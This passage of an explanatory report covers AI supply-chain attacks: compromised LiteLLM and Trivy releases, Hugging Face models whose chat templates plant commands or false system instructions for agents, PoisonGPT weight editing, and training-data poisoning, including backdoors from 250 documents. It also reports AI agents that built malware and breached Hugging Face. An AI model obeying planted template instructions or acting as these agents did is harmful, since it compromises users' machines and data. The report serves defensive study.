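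The download counts are easier to reconcile. FutureSearch's count works out to roughly 1,000 downloads a minute and PyPI's to nearly 800, so they plausibly describe the same event over different lengths of time. PyPI compared its count with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute and concluded that 40–50% of installs were automatically taking the latest version.

### Exposure and confirmed breaches

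Downloads can outnumber breaches because one automated pipeline may download the same package many times a day, and some of the machines will hold nothing worth stealing. FutureSearch also found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM had version rules that allowed the malicious releases, but that figure doesn't show how many installed them.

OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives the largest figures, more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. Its AI-generated summary calls them "impacted", but "exposes", the word in the title, is safer. Hartman reports the security firm Mandiant's estimate for the wider campaign, which is more than 1,000 cloud software environments.

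The best-documented victim is the European Commission, which was breached through Trivy, not LiteLLM. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that the Commission received a compromised version of Trivy through normal update channels. On 19 March, the attackers obtained a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account. They copied about 91.7 GB of compressed data relating to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service. The data included names, email addresses and some email content, and an extortion group published it on 28 March.

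CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy. It bases this on the timing, the kind of credentials the attackers sought and the Commission's use of a compromised version. This evidence is circumstantial, but the three parts are consistent with one another.

Hartman lists the AI company Mercor as the first victim of the campaign to make a confirmed disclosure. Proulx (2026) found that the attackers also made public 70 private code repositories belonging to BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM. Some of Aqua's internal repositories were exposed too. FutureSearch, which had installed the malware, reported minimal damage and no leak of user data.

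### What pinning by hash protects, and what it costs

Pinning means making a pipeline use one exact version of a component. The strongest form specifies the hash, so if anyone changes the contents, the pipeline will reject the changed version or keep using the original. According to Boost Security, Trivy images that users had referenced by hash were unaffected. Pinning also protected people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, because its build specified exact dependencies and didn't pull in the bad packages.

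Pinning a version number is weaker than pinning a hash. After the attack, LiteLLM set its pipeline to install Trivy 0.69.3, Korolevski and Polkovnychenko report. This stopped automatic upgrades, but LiteLLM still had to trust whoever controlled the files published under that number. Dholakia and Jaff planned to move to verified hashes. PyPI likewise advises developers that a list of packages and versions isn't a proper lock file unless it includes hashes.

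A hash can also pin a bad file. When the attackers altered Trivy's release process, they pinned one of its components to the hash of their malicious commit. They described the change as a fix to use "correct checkout pinning", and Boost Security points out that it looked like good security practice.

The main drawback of pinning is that security fixes don't arrive automatically. After the March attack, Snyk advised users to stay on LiteLLM 1.82.6 or earlier until a clean release was available. LiteLLM checked 1.82.6 for known signs of the malware, compared it with the source code and listed it as clean. LiteLLM later disclosed a flaw in how its proxy server checked access keys, which could let an attacker insert database commands. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so a team that had pinned 1.82.6 and stopped updating would have avoided the malware but remained exposed to the flaw.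 The "clean" label was correct, but it covered only tampering, and many users would have assumed it covered more.

Someone therefore has to watch for flaws in pinned components, which is what scanners like Trivy are for. A team that pins everything depends more on its scanner, which is itself a pinned component.

PyPI also suggests waiting before installing new releases, and gives three days as an example. That delay would have outlasted the two and a half hours for which the bad LiteLLM versions were available. A similar delay protected Aqua's commercial products, which deliberately lag behind the open-source Trivy and take in its code only after a security review. Urgent fixes need an exception, and two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default. A delay would not have reliably blocked the moved Trivy tags, because they carried the dates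 of the original releases. A tool that relied on those dates would have treated the new code as years old.

### Limiting what a compromised scanner can steal

Short-lived publishing credentials would probably have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM, because a token that expired within minutes would have been useless five days later. LiteLLM has since adopted trusted publishing, the short-lived-token system that TanStack used. But the TanStack attack showed that short-lived tokens don't protect a job that is already running hostile code.

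It also doesn't protect against someone who can start an official release. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0, despite the improvements made after March. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this to a master key that someone had left in a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it.

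For scanners, the most dependable remedy is to run them where there are no valuable secrets. Dholakia and Jaff set out a plan to separate unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments. If these had been separate in March, the altered Trivy would still have run but would not have found LiteLLM's publishing token. This protection would have worked even if nobody knew the scanner was malicious, and LiteLLM could have kept taking the latest version without putting its releases at the same risk.

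Separation takes work to set up, and some scans need a credential, for example to inspect a private cloud account. CERT-EU recommends giving pipeline credentials only the permissions they need. The Commission's stolen key had management rights over other accounts. A key that could only read one account's settings would have been far less useful to the attackers. An isolated scanner can still read any private code it scans, so teams may also need to restrict its internet access to stop it sending that code elsewhere.

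## Model files on public hubs

Trivy's users ran the scanner in their own pipelines, but Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing AI models and datasets, scans uploads itself so that people can see a warning before they download them. On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories (folders of files with a history of their changes) on the hub. Five were malicious. When Düzgün (2026) published the results a day later in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, through a project called Malspark, all five were still online and had 2,428 downloads between them.

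### What comes with the weights

A downloaded model includes its weights and several files that tell software how to use them. A configuration file gives the model's type and dimensions. If ordinary software can't load the model, the repository may include its own Python code, which the configuration file points to. The chat template is a small program that turns the conversation so far into the exact text the model reads before each reply. It can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. The uploader usually also includes a model card describing the model.

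The file format determines how much of a model file can do harm on its own. Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, can run code as soon as someone opens the file. Safetensors stores only weights, and its loader rejects any file unless the declared weights fill it exactly. GGUF, the usual format for running language models on a personal computer, stores the weights, settings and chat template in a single file. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read the parts that the file's header points to and ignore the rest.

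Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* lists three automatic scans. ClamAV, an antivirus program, looks for known malware. PickleScan looks for dangerous code in pickle files, and a third scanner looks for passwords and keys that people uploaded by mistake. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, model pages also show results from the security company JFrog, whose scanner analyses any code it finds because such code isn't always malicious. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) described Hugging Face as the only major hub with integrated scanners.

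| Part of the download | What the hub's main scans look for | What the format adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Known malware; dangerous code in pickle files | Safetensors allows only weights; GGUF allows extra bytes after them |
| Configuration and loading code | Known malware; exposed passwords and keys | No protection, since the code is in separate files |
| Chat template | Known malware; exposed passwords and keys | No protection; GGUF stores it inside the model file, other formats beside it |
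| Model card | Known malware; exposed passwords and keys | No protection |

A signature can cover every part in the table, but it can only detect changes made after signing. None of these checks tests the model's outputs.

### A hidden program and a late change of template

Two of the five malicious models came from an account called Mir2k. Each contained an 11.47 MB Windows program that could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. Mir2k had placed the program after the weights, in a part of the file that GGUF software never reads, so the models loaded and produced normal output.

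ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. PickleScan raised none because these weren't pickle files. The antivirus result is harder to explain, but it has several likely causes. In the first model, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have found nothing. In the second, Mir2k had compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software recognises.

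The antivirus scan may also never have reached the hidden program because of file size. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that the hub scans every file, and Cisco, which supplies an updated version of ClamAV for the hub, says the same. But *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites Hugging Face's documentation for a limit of 2 GB. A user had already reported in *ClamAV*, a thread on the hub's forum, that the program can't scan anything larger. One of Mir2k's models has nine billion weights, which take up about 4.5 GB at four bits each.

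The lack of a warning on a model's Hugging Face page doesn't show that its files were scanned. Hugging Face marks scanned files "ok" or "infected", and a file with neither label may be waiting for its scan or may have caused an error.

The models Mir2k uploaded on 22 and 24 November contained a hidden program, but their chat templates were clean. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of code. Pasting that line into a Windows command window would extract the hidden program and start it. Loading the model wasn't enough to cause an infection. Anyone who downloaded the models before the 26th still has the program on disk, though nothing in those versions would start it.

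Hugging Face scans files again at each commit, so the new templates should have triggered a new scan. Scanning more often would not have helped, because the templates contained instructions in ordinary words, which neither a list of known malware nor a test for pickle code covers. Detecting those instructions required reading the text of the templates. Düzgün's scan did this for 572,184 templates without running any. The company Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, sixteen months before Düzgün found them in real attacks.

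The other three models, from an account called timdedid, were identical copies of a much smaller model and had no hidden program. If the user's message contained a common phrase, their template added a false system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack would work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown. The Safetensors format would have kept out Mir2k's hidden program but not timdedid's instruction, because models in that format come with the same kind of template in a separate file.

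Düzgün reports more than 2,400 victims in the headline but explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. No one has established how many machines the malware infected. Cornelißen queried the hub on 29 November and found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. On the same day, a copy of one timdedid file, downloaded 173 times, was still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models. Cornelißen identified the copy without downloading it, by matching its hash to the one Düzgün had published. The match was good evidence here because someone had already examined the original and found it malicious.

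Malspark also published a tool, gguf-radar, that inspects templates, finds unread bytes and rebuilds a clean GGUF file without changing the weights. Cornelißen, who had not tested it, warns that a clean result doesn't make an unknown source trustworthy. That is right, partly because the rebuilt file would keep any changes someone had made to the weights before upload.

### Code that runs before the weights load

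Two days before the Malspark scan, JFrog reported an attack through the loading code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. On 24 November, a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Its configuration file pointed to Python code that stole passwords and keys from the machine running it. Loading software runs such code only if the user has turned on an option to trust it, but does so before reading any weights.

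The attacker had put the same code in two pickle files and tried to break out of the restricted environment in which software normally processes chat templates. Recent defaults block both routes. PyTorch, the library most models use, has blocked code in pickle files by default since version 2.6, and Hugging Face's loading library confines templates to such an environment. Some servers that process templates in other ways remain exposed. Users can also still choose to trust a repository's code, because some legitimate models require it.

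Fourteen seconds after the model was uploaded, its code ran on the machine that had created it and sent that machine's secrets to a public repository. The secrets showed that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had probably built, uploaded and tested the model. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent. Five hours later, the same account, now renamed, published a second model, which had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning on it. PickleScan would have had nothing to examine because all the harmful code was in ordinary Python files.

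Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day. The places where the code would have sent stolen data were empty, so JFrog knows of no victims other than the agent.

### How rare malicious models are

Five malicious repositories out of 3,273,389 is about one in 650,000. However, Mir2k's method of hiding a program works only in repositories that use GGUF. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts their number at 226,310, which makes the rate about one in 45,000. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed the original model's safety training. Such models deserve extra care because a stranger has usually modified them, but few are malware. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 with such labels in July.

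A different search found far more malicious models. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, examined 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They confirmed 41 as malicious, or about one in 2,600. They describe only two as real-world malware, which suggests that many of the others were tests or demonstrations. They found no malicious models among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other hubs.

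Düzgün reported hidden bytes and hostile templates in GGUF models, whereas Ali and Case ran each model and watched what it did to the computer. Their system, ModelShield, loads a model in isolation, gives it a made-up input and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to the internet. It then compares sequences of requests with 195 attack patterns. For example, it raises an alarm if a model reads a password file and then sends a similar amount of data over the network, but not if the model only reads the file.

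Of the 41 malicious models, PickleScan detected 23 and ModelScan, a similar tool, detected 12. ModelAudit did best among the existing scanners with 38. This comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 are the models that ModelShield found. To look for others, Ali and Case ran the existing scanners on 10,000 of the models:

| Result on 10,000 models | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one existing scanner | 565 |
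| Malicious on manual inspection | 8 |
| False alarms | 557 |
| Malicious models that ModelShield also caught | 5 of 8 |

Only about one alarm in 70 was real. When malicious models are this rare, even a modest false alarm rate produces far more warnings about harmless models than malicious ones, and users may learn to ignore the warnings. On a separate test set, ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. In 23 of those 37, the hidden code ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner.

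One of the two real-world cases was easy to spot by eye because the model supposedly needed about 300 MB of weights, but its main file was 10.2 kB. The model opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the machine, and it was downloaded 108 times over three days without a warning from the hub's scanners.

Neither search provides much evidence about how many models have tampered weights. A scanner that reads templates and leftover bytes doesn't test the weights. ModelShield runs the model, but a language model makes the same requests to the operating system whether its answer is true or false. Finding five malicious repositories in over three million is reassuring about one way of hiding malware, but that figure isn't a count of altered models.

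### An edited model under a lookalike name

In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated such an alteration, which it called PoisonGPT. The company edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to walk on the moon. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which leaves out the "h" in the group's name.

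Mithril used a published technique called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which changes a single table of weights W in one layer of the model:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

The vector v responds strongly to the chosen subject, and u pushes the layer's output towards the new "fact". For an unrelated input x, the product vᵀx is close to zero, so W′x is almost the same as Wx and the model answers as before. On a benchmark for toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. (Poisoned training data can produce similar changes by another route.)

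PoisonGPT could give its false answer without hidden code or a hostile template, so a malware scanner would have been correct to pass it. Converting the weights to safetensors would have preserved the false answer. Users could best protect themselves against this particular upload by noticing the missing letter in the uploader's name.

People still miss such details. In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS copied the model card of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word and added loading code that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter* (2026), the copy was among the hub's top trending repositories and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. That is over 80 times as many as Düzgün's five models combined, so a low share of malicious repositories doesn't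 guarantee a low share of malicious downloads.

### The right name with a new owner

Checking the spelling of a model's name doesn't help if someone else has taken over the author's username. Software usually fetches a model by its author's username and the model's name, as in `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when an author deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the username again. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old address, and software that relied on that address would fetch it.

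If a model's author deletes their account without transferring the model, users see an error until someone else registers the name. After a transfer to another organisation, users see no error, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one so that existing software keeps working. If the first organisation then deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect. The software works throughout, so its users have no reason to investigate.

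Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial services. Google put a green check mark beside Hugging Face models that it had verified for use on Vertex AI, its platform for running models. Some of those models were listed under accounts that no longer existed on the hub. The researchers registered one of the account names, uploaded a model containing their own code and gained access to the container in which Vertex AI ran it. They did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Google's check mark had been correct for the earlier model, but the service also showed it for the new model at the same address.

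Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks every day for models whose authors have disappeared and stops Vertex AI customers from deploying them. But in September 2025 the two researchers wrote that the underlying problem remained for any organisation that fetches models by name alone. They had found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects.

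Pinning a model to one commit and hash avoids the problem. Cornelißen recommends doing this and keeping an approved copy on an internal server. Users who had pinned the 24 November version would also not have received Mir2k's later templates, but that version already contained the hidden program.

### What a model signature stops

One signature in the OpenSSF format that Maruseac and colleagues describe can cover a model's weights, configuration, tokenizers (the files that split text into pieces for the model) and datasets, in any file format. If someone replaced a signed chat template, the check would fail, just as it would for replaced weights.

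Model hubs can themselves come under attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the intruder got in by uploading a malicious dataset and exploiting flaws in the software that processed it, and it reached internal databases and service credentials. An intruder with enough control over a hub could replace both a model and its published hash, but could not produce the original developer's signature without the developer's key.

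Signatures also help with lookalike names, but only if the user knows whose signature to expect. Mithril could have signed PoisonGPT as EleuterAI, and the signature would have been valid. A user who told the software to accept only EleutherAI's identity would have seen the check fail. The format also allows self-signed certificates and bare keys, but users can't confirm who signed a model with these unless they have learned from another source whose key it is.

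A signature does not reveal changes made to a model before it was signed. If an EleutherAI employee had made Mithril's edit before release, the model would still output the false claim that Gagarin landed on the moon, and its official signature would be valid because signing software does not test a model's answers.

OpenSSF has tried to make signing easier by having the hub do it. Its *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's hub, that automatically signs each model during upload with the identity of the uploader's account. Anyone can then see a "signed" status on the model's page. Developers don't have to learn a new tool, which probably matters a great deal for adoption. But the protection starts only at upload, so tampering between training and upload goes undetected, and the signature identifies an account without verifying who is behind it. Under this system, Mir2k's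 models would have carried a "signed" status on 24 November and again, with a new signature, on the 26th.

If a hub's signatures identified accounts only by name, someone who re-registered an abandoned name could sign as its previous owner. Including a permanent account number in each signature would prevent this. The attacker JFrog reported changed names within hours, but the account's number stayed the same.

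Adoption is still limited. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has, since March 2025, signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC. OpenSSF lists Kaggle and NGC as hubs that have integrated the format, but describes the work at Kaggle as an experiment. Wider use may depend on Hugging Face, which hosts many more models and which NVIDIA has moved to buy.

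## Training corpora whose filters check form and not truth

A signature on a model can also cover the datasets it was trained on, but only if there are files to sign. LAION-400M, a popular dataset for training models that connect pictures with words, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions. Anyone who wants the pictures themselves has to download them from the original websites. Curators publish such lists because storing images is expensive and distributing copies can cause privacy and copyright problems.

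The curator collects one set of images, and each user trains on another, downloaded from the same addresses months or years later. The two sets are usually much alike, but the list of addresses can't show whether they are.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how an outsider could exploit that delay. All ten image datasets they examined included addresses on domains whose registration had lapsed. In LAION-400M, these domains accounted for 0.71% of the images. Anyone who registers one of them can replace its images for everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards, an attack the researchers call split-view poisoning.

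At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 images, would have cost about $60 a year. Some attacks need far fewer images. When researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of the dataset and trained a model on it, they could make the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

A newly released list of image addresses can already be out of date. Curators spent nearly a year collecting the addresses for another dataset, COYO-700M, and some domains expired in the meantime. On the day the dataset came out, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

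To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each list, left them empty and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already tried to poison the datasets this way and found none. One domain had changed its owner and its images, but the new owner was a domain reseller showing advertisements.

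Text datasets have a similar weakness. Many include Wikipedia, which their curators copy from snapshots that it publishes on a regular schedule. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot is taken before they do, it accurately records the false text and still contains it after the page is corrected.

Because Wikipedia's snapshot schedule is public, an attacker could time an edit just before a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning and estimated that it could have reached 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits to test this, and they expect Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker below that figure. Their main remedy is a delay, which also helps with new software packages. They estimate that if Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and let trusted editors correct it, the editors would catch about 90% of the vandalism,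 compared with 50% after five minutes.

### What a content hash rejects

Carlini and colleagues recommend that curators who distribute datasets as lists of image addresses also publish a hash of every image, so that users can discard downloads that don't match. This fully protects against a swapped image if the curator computed the hash before the swap.

A strict hash check also discards many harmless images, because websites resize, crop and reformat pictures, which changes their hashes. The researchers measured the loss on Conceptual Captions 3M, an image dataset from 2018 for which they had the original files. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available, although the researchers found no sign of poisoning in this dataset.

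A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would save most of those images. But it would provide little protection, because attackers can craft a poisoned picture whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

LAION's lists of more than two billion images already came with hashes, but these covered only each image's address and caption, so they would still have matched after someone replaced the image. Two older face datasets included hashes of the images, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the curators, six datasets published image hashes, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after their paper had no image hashes.

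CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* reports that later joint guidance from the NSA and other government agencies warns of both expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits. According to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*, the guidance repeats the $60 figure and recommends hash checks, formal certification by data and model providers, and regular re-scraping by curators. Each re-scrape would produce fresh hashes, which would keep harmless changes from piling up. But if a curator re-scraped after a domain had changed hands, the new hash would be computed from the new owner's image, and every later check would accept that image.

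### How curation filters work

Language models learn mostly from ordinary web pages, which often have no trusted original to compare them with. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, collected 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl. Nobody can read that many, so developers rely on software to choose which pages to use.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps in preparing a training corpus. A program extracts the main text from each page, identifies its language, applies rules about its form and removes near-duplicates. The rules cover properties such as length, repetition and the ratio of symbols to words. Some pipelines add a classifier, a small model that scores how closely each page resembles examples of good text.

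*CuraWeb* (2026), which presents one such pipeline, acknowledges that rules work on "surface-level heuristics" and can't reliably identify incoherent or illogical text. It therefore adds a model that scores every document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and a low score on any of these excludes the document. This step reduced the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. It probably removed a lot of rubbish, but none of the four scores measures accuracy, so a clear, coherent and complete article containing a false claim could score well on all of them.

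Rules about form also remove good pages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a common set of rules, applied at the standard thresholds, would have removed 80–88% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in web pages about science, code and mathematics, including a substantial amount of high-quality material. The model's developers wrote separate rules for each subject instead.

Developers can legitimately use these filters to give a model more useful text for each hour of training. Problems arise when someone downstream reads "filtered for quality" and concludes that somebody checked the facts.

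### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier researchers usually measured poisoning as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If an attack's success depended on that share, an attacker would need more poisoned documents to affect a larger model, because larger models train on more data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested data poisoning by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

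The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, or how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. They considered an increase of 50 a clear sign of garbled text, and the successful attacks produced increases of more than 200. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect.

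For the largest model, the poisoned share was tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016%

This makes a filter's success rate less reassuring than it sounds. If an attacker got 25,000 poisoned documents into a crawl, a filter that caught 99% of them would still leave 250. The dataset's documentation could correctly state that the corpus is more than 99.999% clean, even though training a model on it would plant a backdoor.

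The behaviour in these experiments, producing gibberish after a trigger, was narrow, easy to measure and perhaps easy to learn. Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, as it did when they poisoned fine-tuning data. But further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the original training data would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

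Nor does the fixed number apply to every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model becomes at ordinary text when part of its training data is bad. They trained pairs of models that differed only in the poisoned share, ε, and compared their perplexity on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × εᵃ

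The values of C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the damage grows with the share, so 250 documents in a large corpus would probably not noticeably affect general quality, and so a developer who tracked only general quality would be unlikely to notice a backdoor.

### From a web comment to a training corpus

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, whereas an outsider would have to get them past a crawler and a set of filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the chances of passing each stage:

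P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get the first number, they searched 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the other two, they replaced real comments with test ones in saved copies of pages, so that nothing appeared on a live website. They then ran the copies through the text extractor and filters used to build Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus.

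If an attacker wanted 250 poisoned pages to survive, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, they would have to attempt about 250 ÷ 0.00134 ≈ 186,000 pages. The losses along the way would look like this:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 186,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,324 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,547 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,310 |
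| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 529 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 249 |

The 186,000 pages are about one in every 11,600 in the October 2026 crawl. The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, because most of those pages have no comment section.

The attack is also harder because many pages with comments don't accept new ones from strangers. Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) had forms that people could use without an account. The researchers acknowledge that websites may also block automated posts in ways that don't show up in a saved page. Developers who use different filters from Dolma 3's would get different odds.

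The figure of 250 may not apply to short comments either. The poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the test comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Nobody has shown that 250 comments that short would plant a backdoor, so 186,000 pages is better read as an illustration of scale than as an estimate of what a working attack would need.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%.

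The filters removed nearly 95% of the pages whose poisoned comments had survived text extraction, but they removed most pages of this kind whatever the comments said. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for poisoned ones, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant.

A false comment can get through partly because the filters score the whole page, and a short comment has little effect on that score. In one test, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every stage, with a quality score nearly 300 times the minimum for its topic.

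Advertisements did not work as a route into training corpora. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on archived pages and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty, because advertising networks fill them only when someone opens the page in a browser. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, they still found no text by advertisers that a crawler would have captured. This protection was a side effect of how web advertising works.

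Developers sometimes have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues did this to several hundred poisoned pages with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Random gibberish survived in only 1.2% of pages, so rewriting would probably have stopped the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. But claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3%. Even when it kept the planted claim, the model did what the researchers had asked, which was to produce a well-written version of the page.

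### Poison that websites already serve

Some website owners are already trying to poison AI training data, mostly in protest at companies that copy their pages. Zhang and colleagues studied three of the tools they use. Poison Fountain, released in December 2025, is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can forward AI crawlers' requests to it, so the crawlers receive its output instead of the real page. The other two, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time.

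Site owners don't always aim poisoned pages at every crawler. By default, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in for forum websites, lists the poisoned pages in the site's robots.txt file, where owners list addresses they want crawlers to avoid. A crawler that follows the file would not collect those pages.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, and three researchers checked a sample of 322 by hand. They looked for false facts, broken logic, misused programming functions and functions that don't exist. They found at least one defect in 109 of 164 code samples (66.5%) and in 110 of 158 text samples (69.6%). One text fluently reported a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. The audit covered only Poison Fountain's output, and ordinary code has bugs too, so the 66.5% figure doesn't measure how much worse Poison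 Fountain's code is.

The researchers then ran the code through the published filters for StarCoder2, an open family of coding models. The filters passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain samples and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the audited samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, about one percentage point less than before filtering. The poisoned code was better than real code by some formal measures. Nearly all of it had valid syntax, and only 3.0% referred to software components that the checker could not find, compared with 10.0% in The Stack, a curated collection of real code.

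These filters would process Poison Fountain's output only if someone uploaded it to a public repository, because StarCoder2 takes its code from repositories, not from web pages.

For text, the results varied widely with the filters. FineWeb, C4 and DCLM are three well-known training corpora that draw on Common Crawl, and Zhang and colleagues reproduced the filters for each:

| Text | Passed FineWeb's filters | Passed C4's filters | Passed DCLM's filters |
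|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM's filters appear to offer excellent protection, but they removed genuine documentation just as thoroughly. Most of Poison Fountain's text reads like technical documentation, and most of the removals came from a single rule that requires a high proportion of words to contain a letter. FineWeb's filters kept the poisoned documentation far more often than the real kind. (The low rates for unfiltered web pages partly reflect language, since only 28.1% of those pages were in English.)

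Whether FineWeb's filters accepted a page of nonsense could depend on punctuation alone. Zhang and colleagues built their own tarpit pages from computer-generated nonsense, and 91.9% passed the filters. When they removed only the full stops at the ends of paragraphs, the figure fell to 16.4%.

Classifiers did no better at telling false from true. One that scores pages for educational value gave Poison Fountain's text an average of 1.21 and real FineWeb pages 1.14. The researchers also gave six general-purpose language models the checklist that the human auditors had used. The human auditors' agreement with each other was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, while the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. Better models may close this gap, but for now a developer can't rely on one in the pipeline to check facts.

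### What reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

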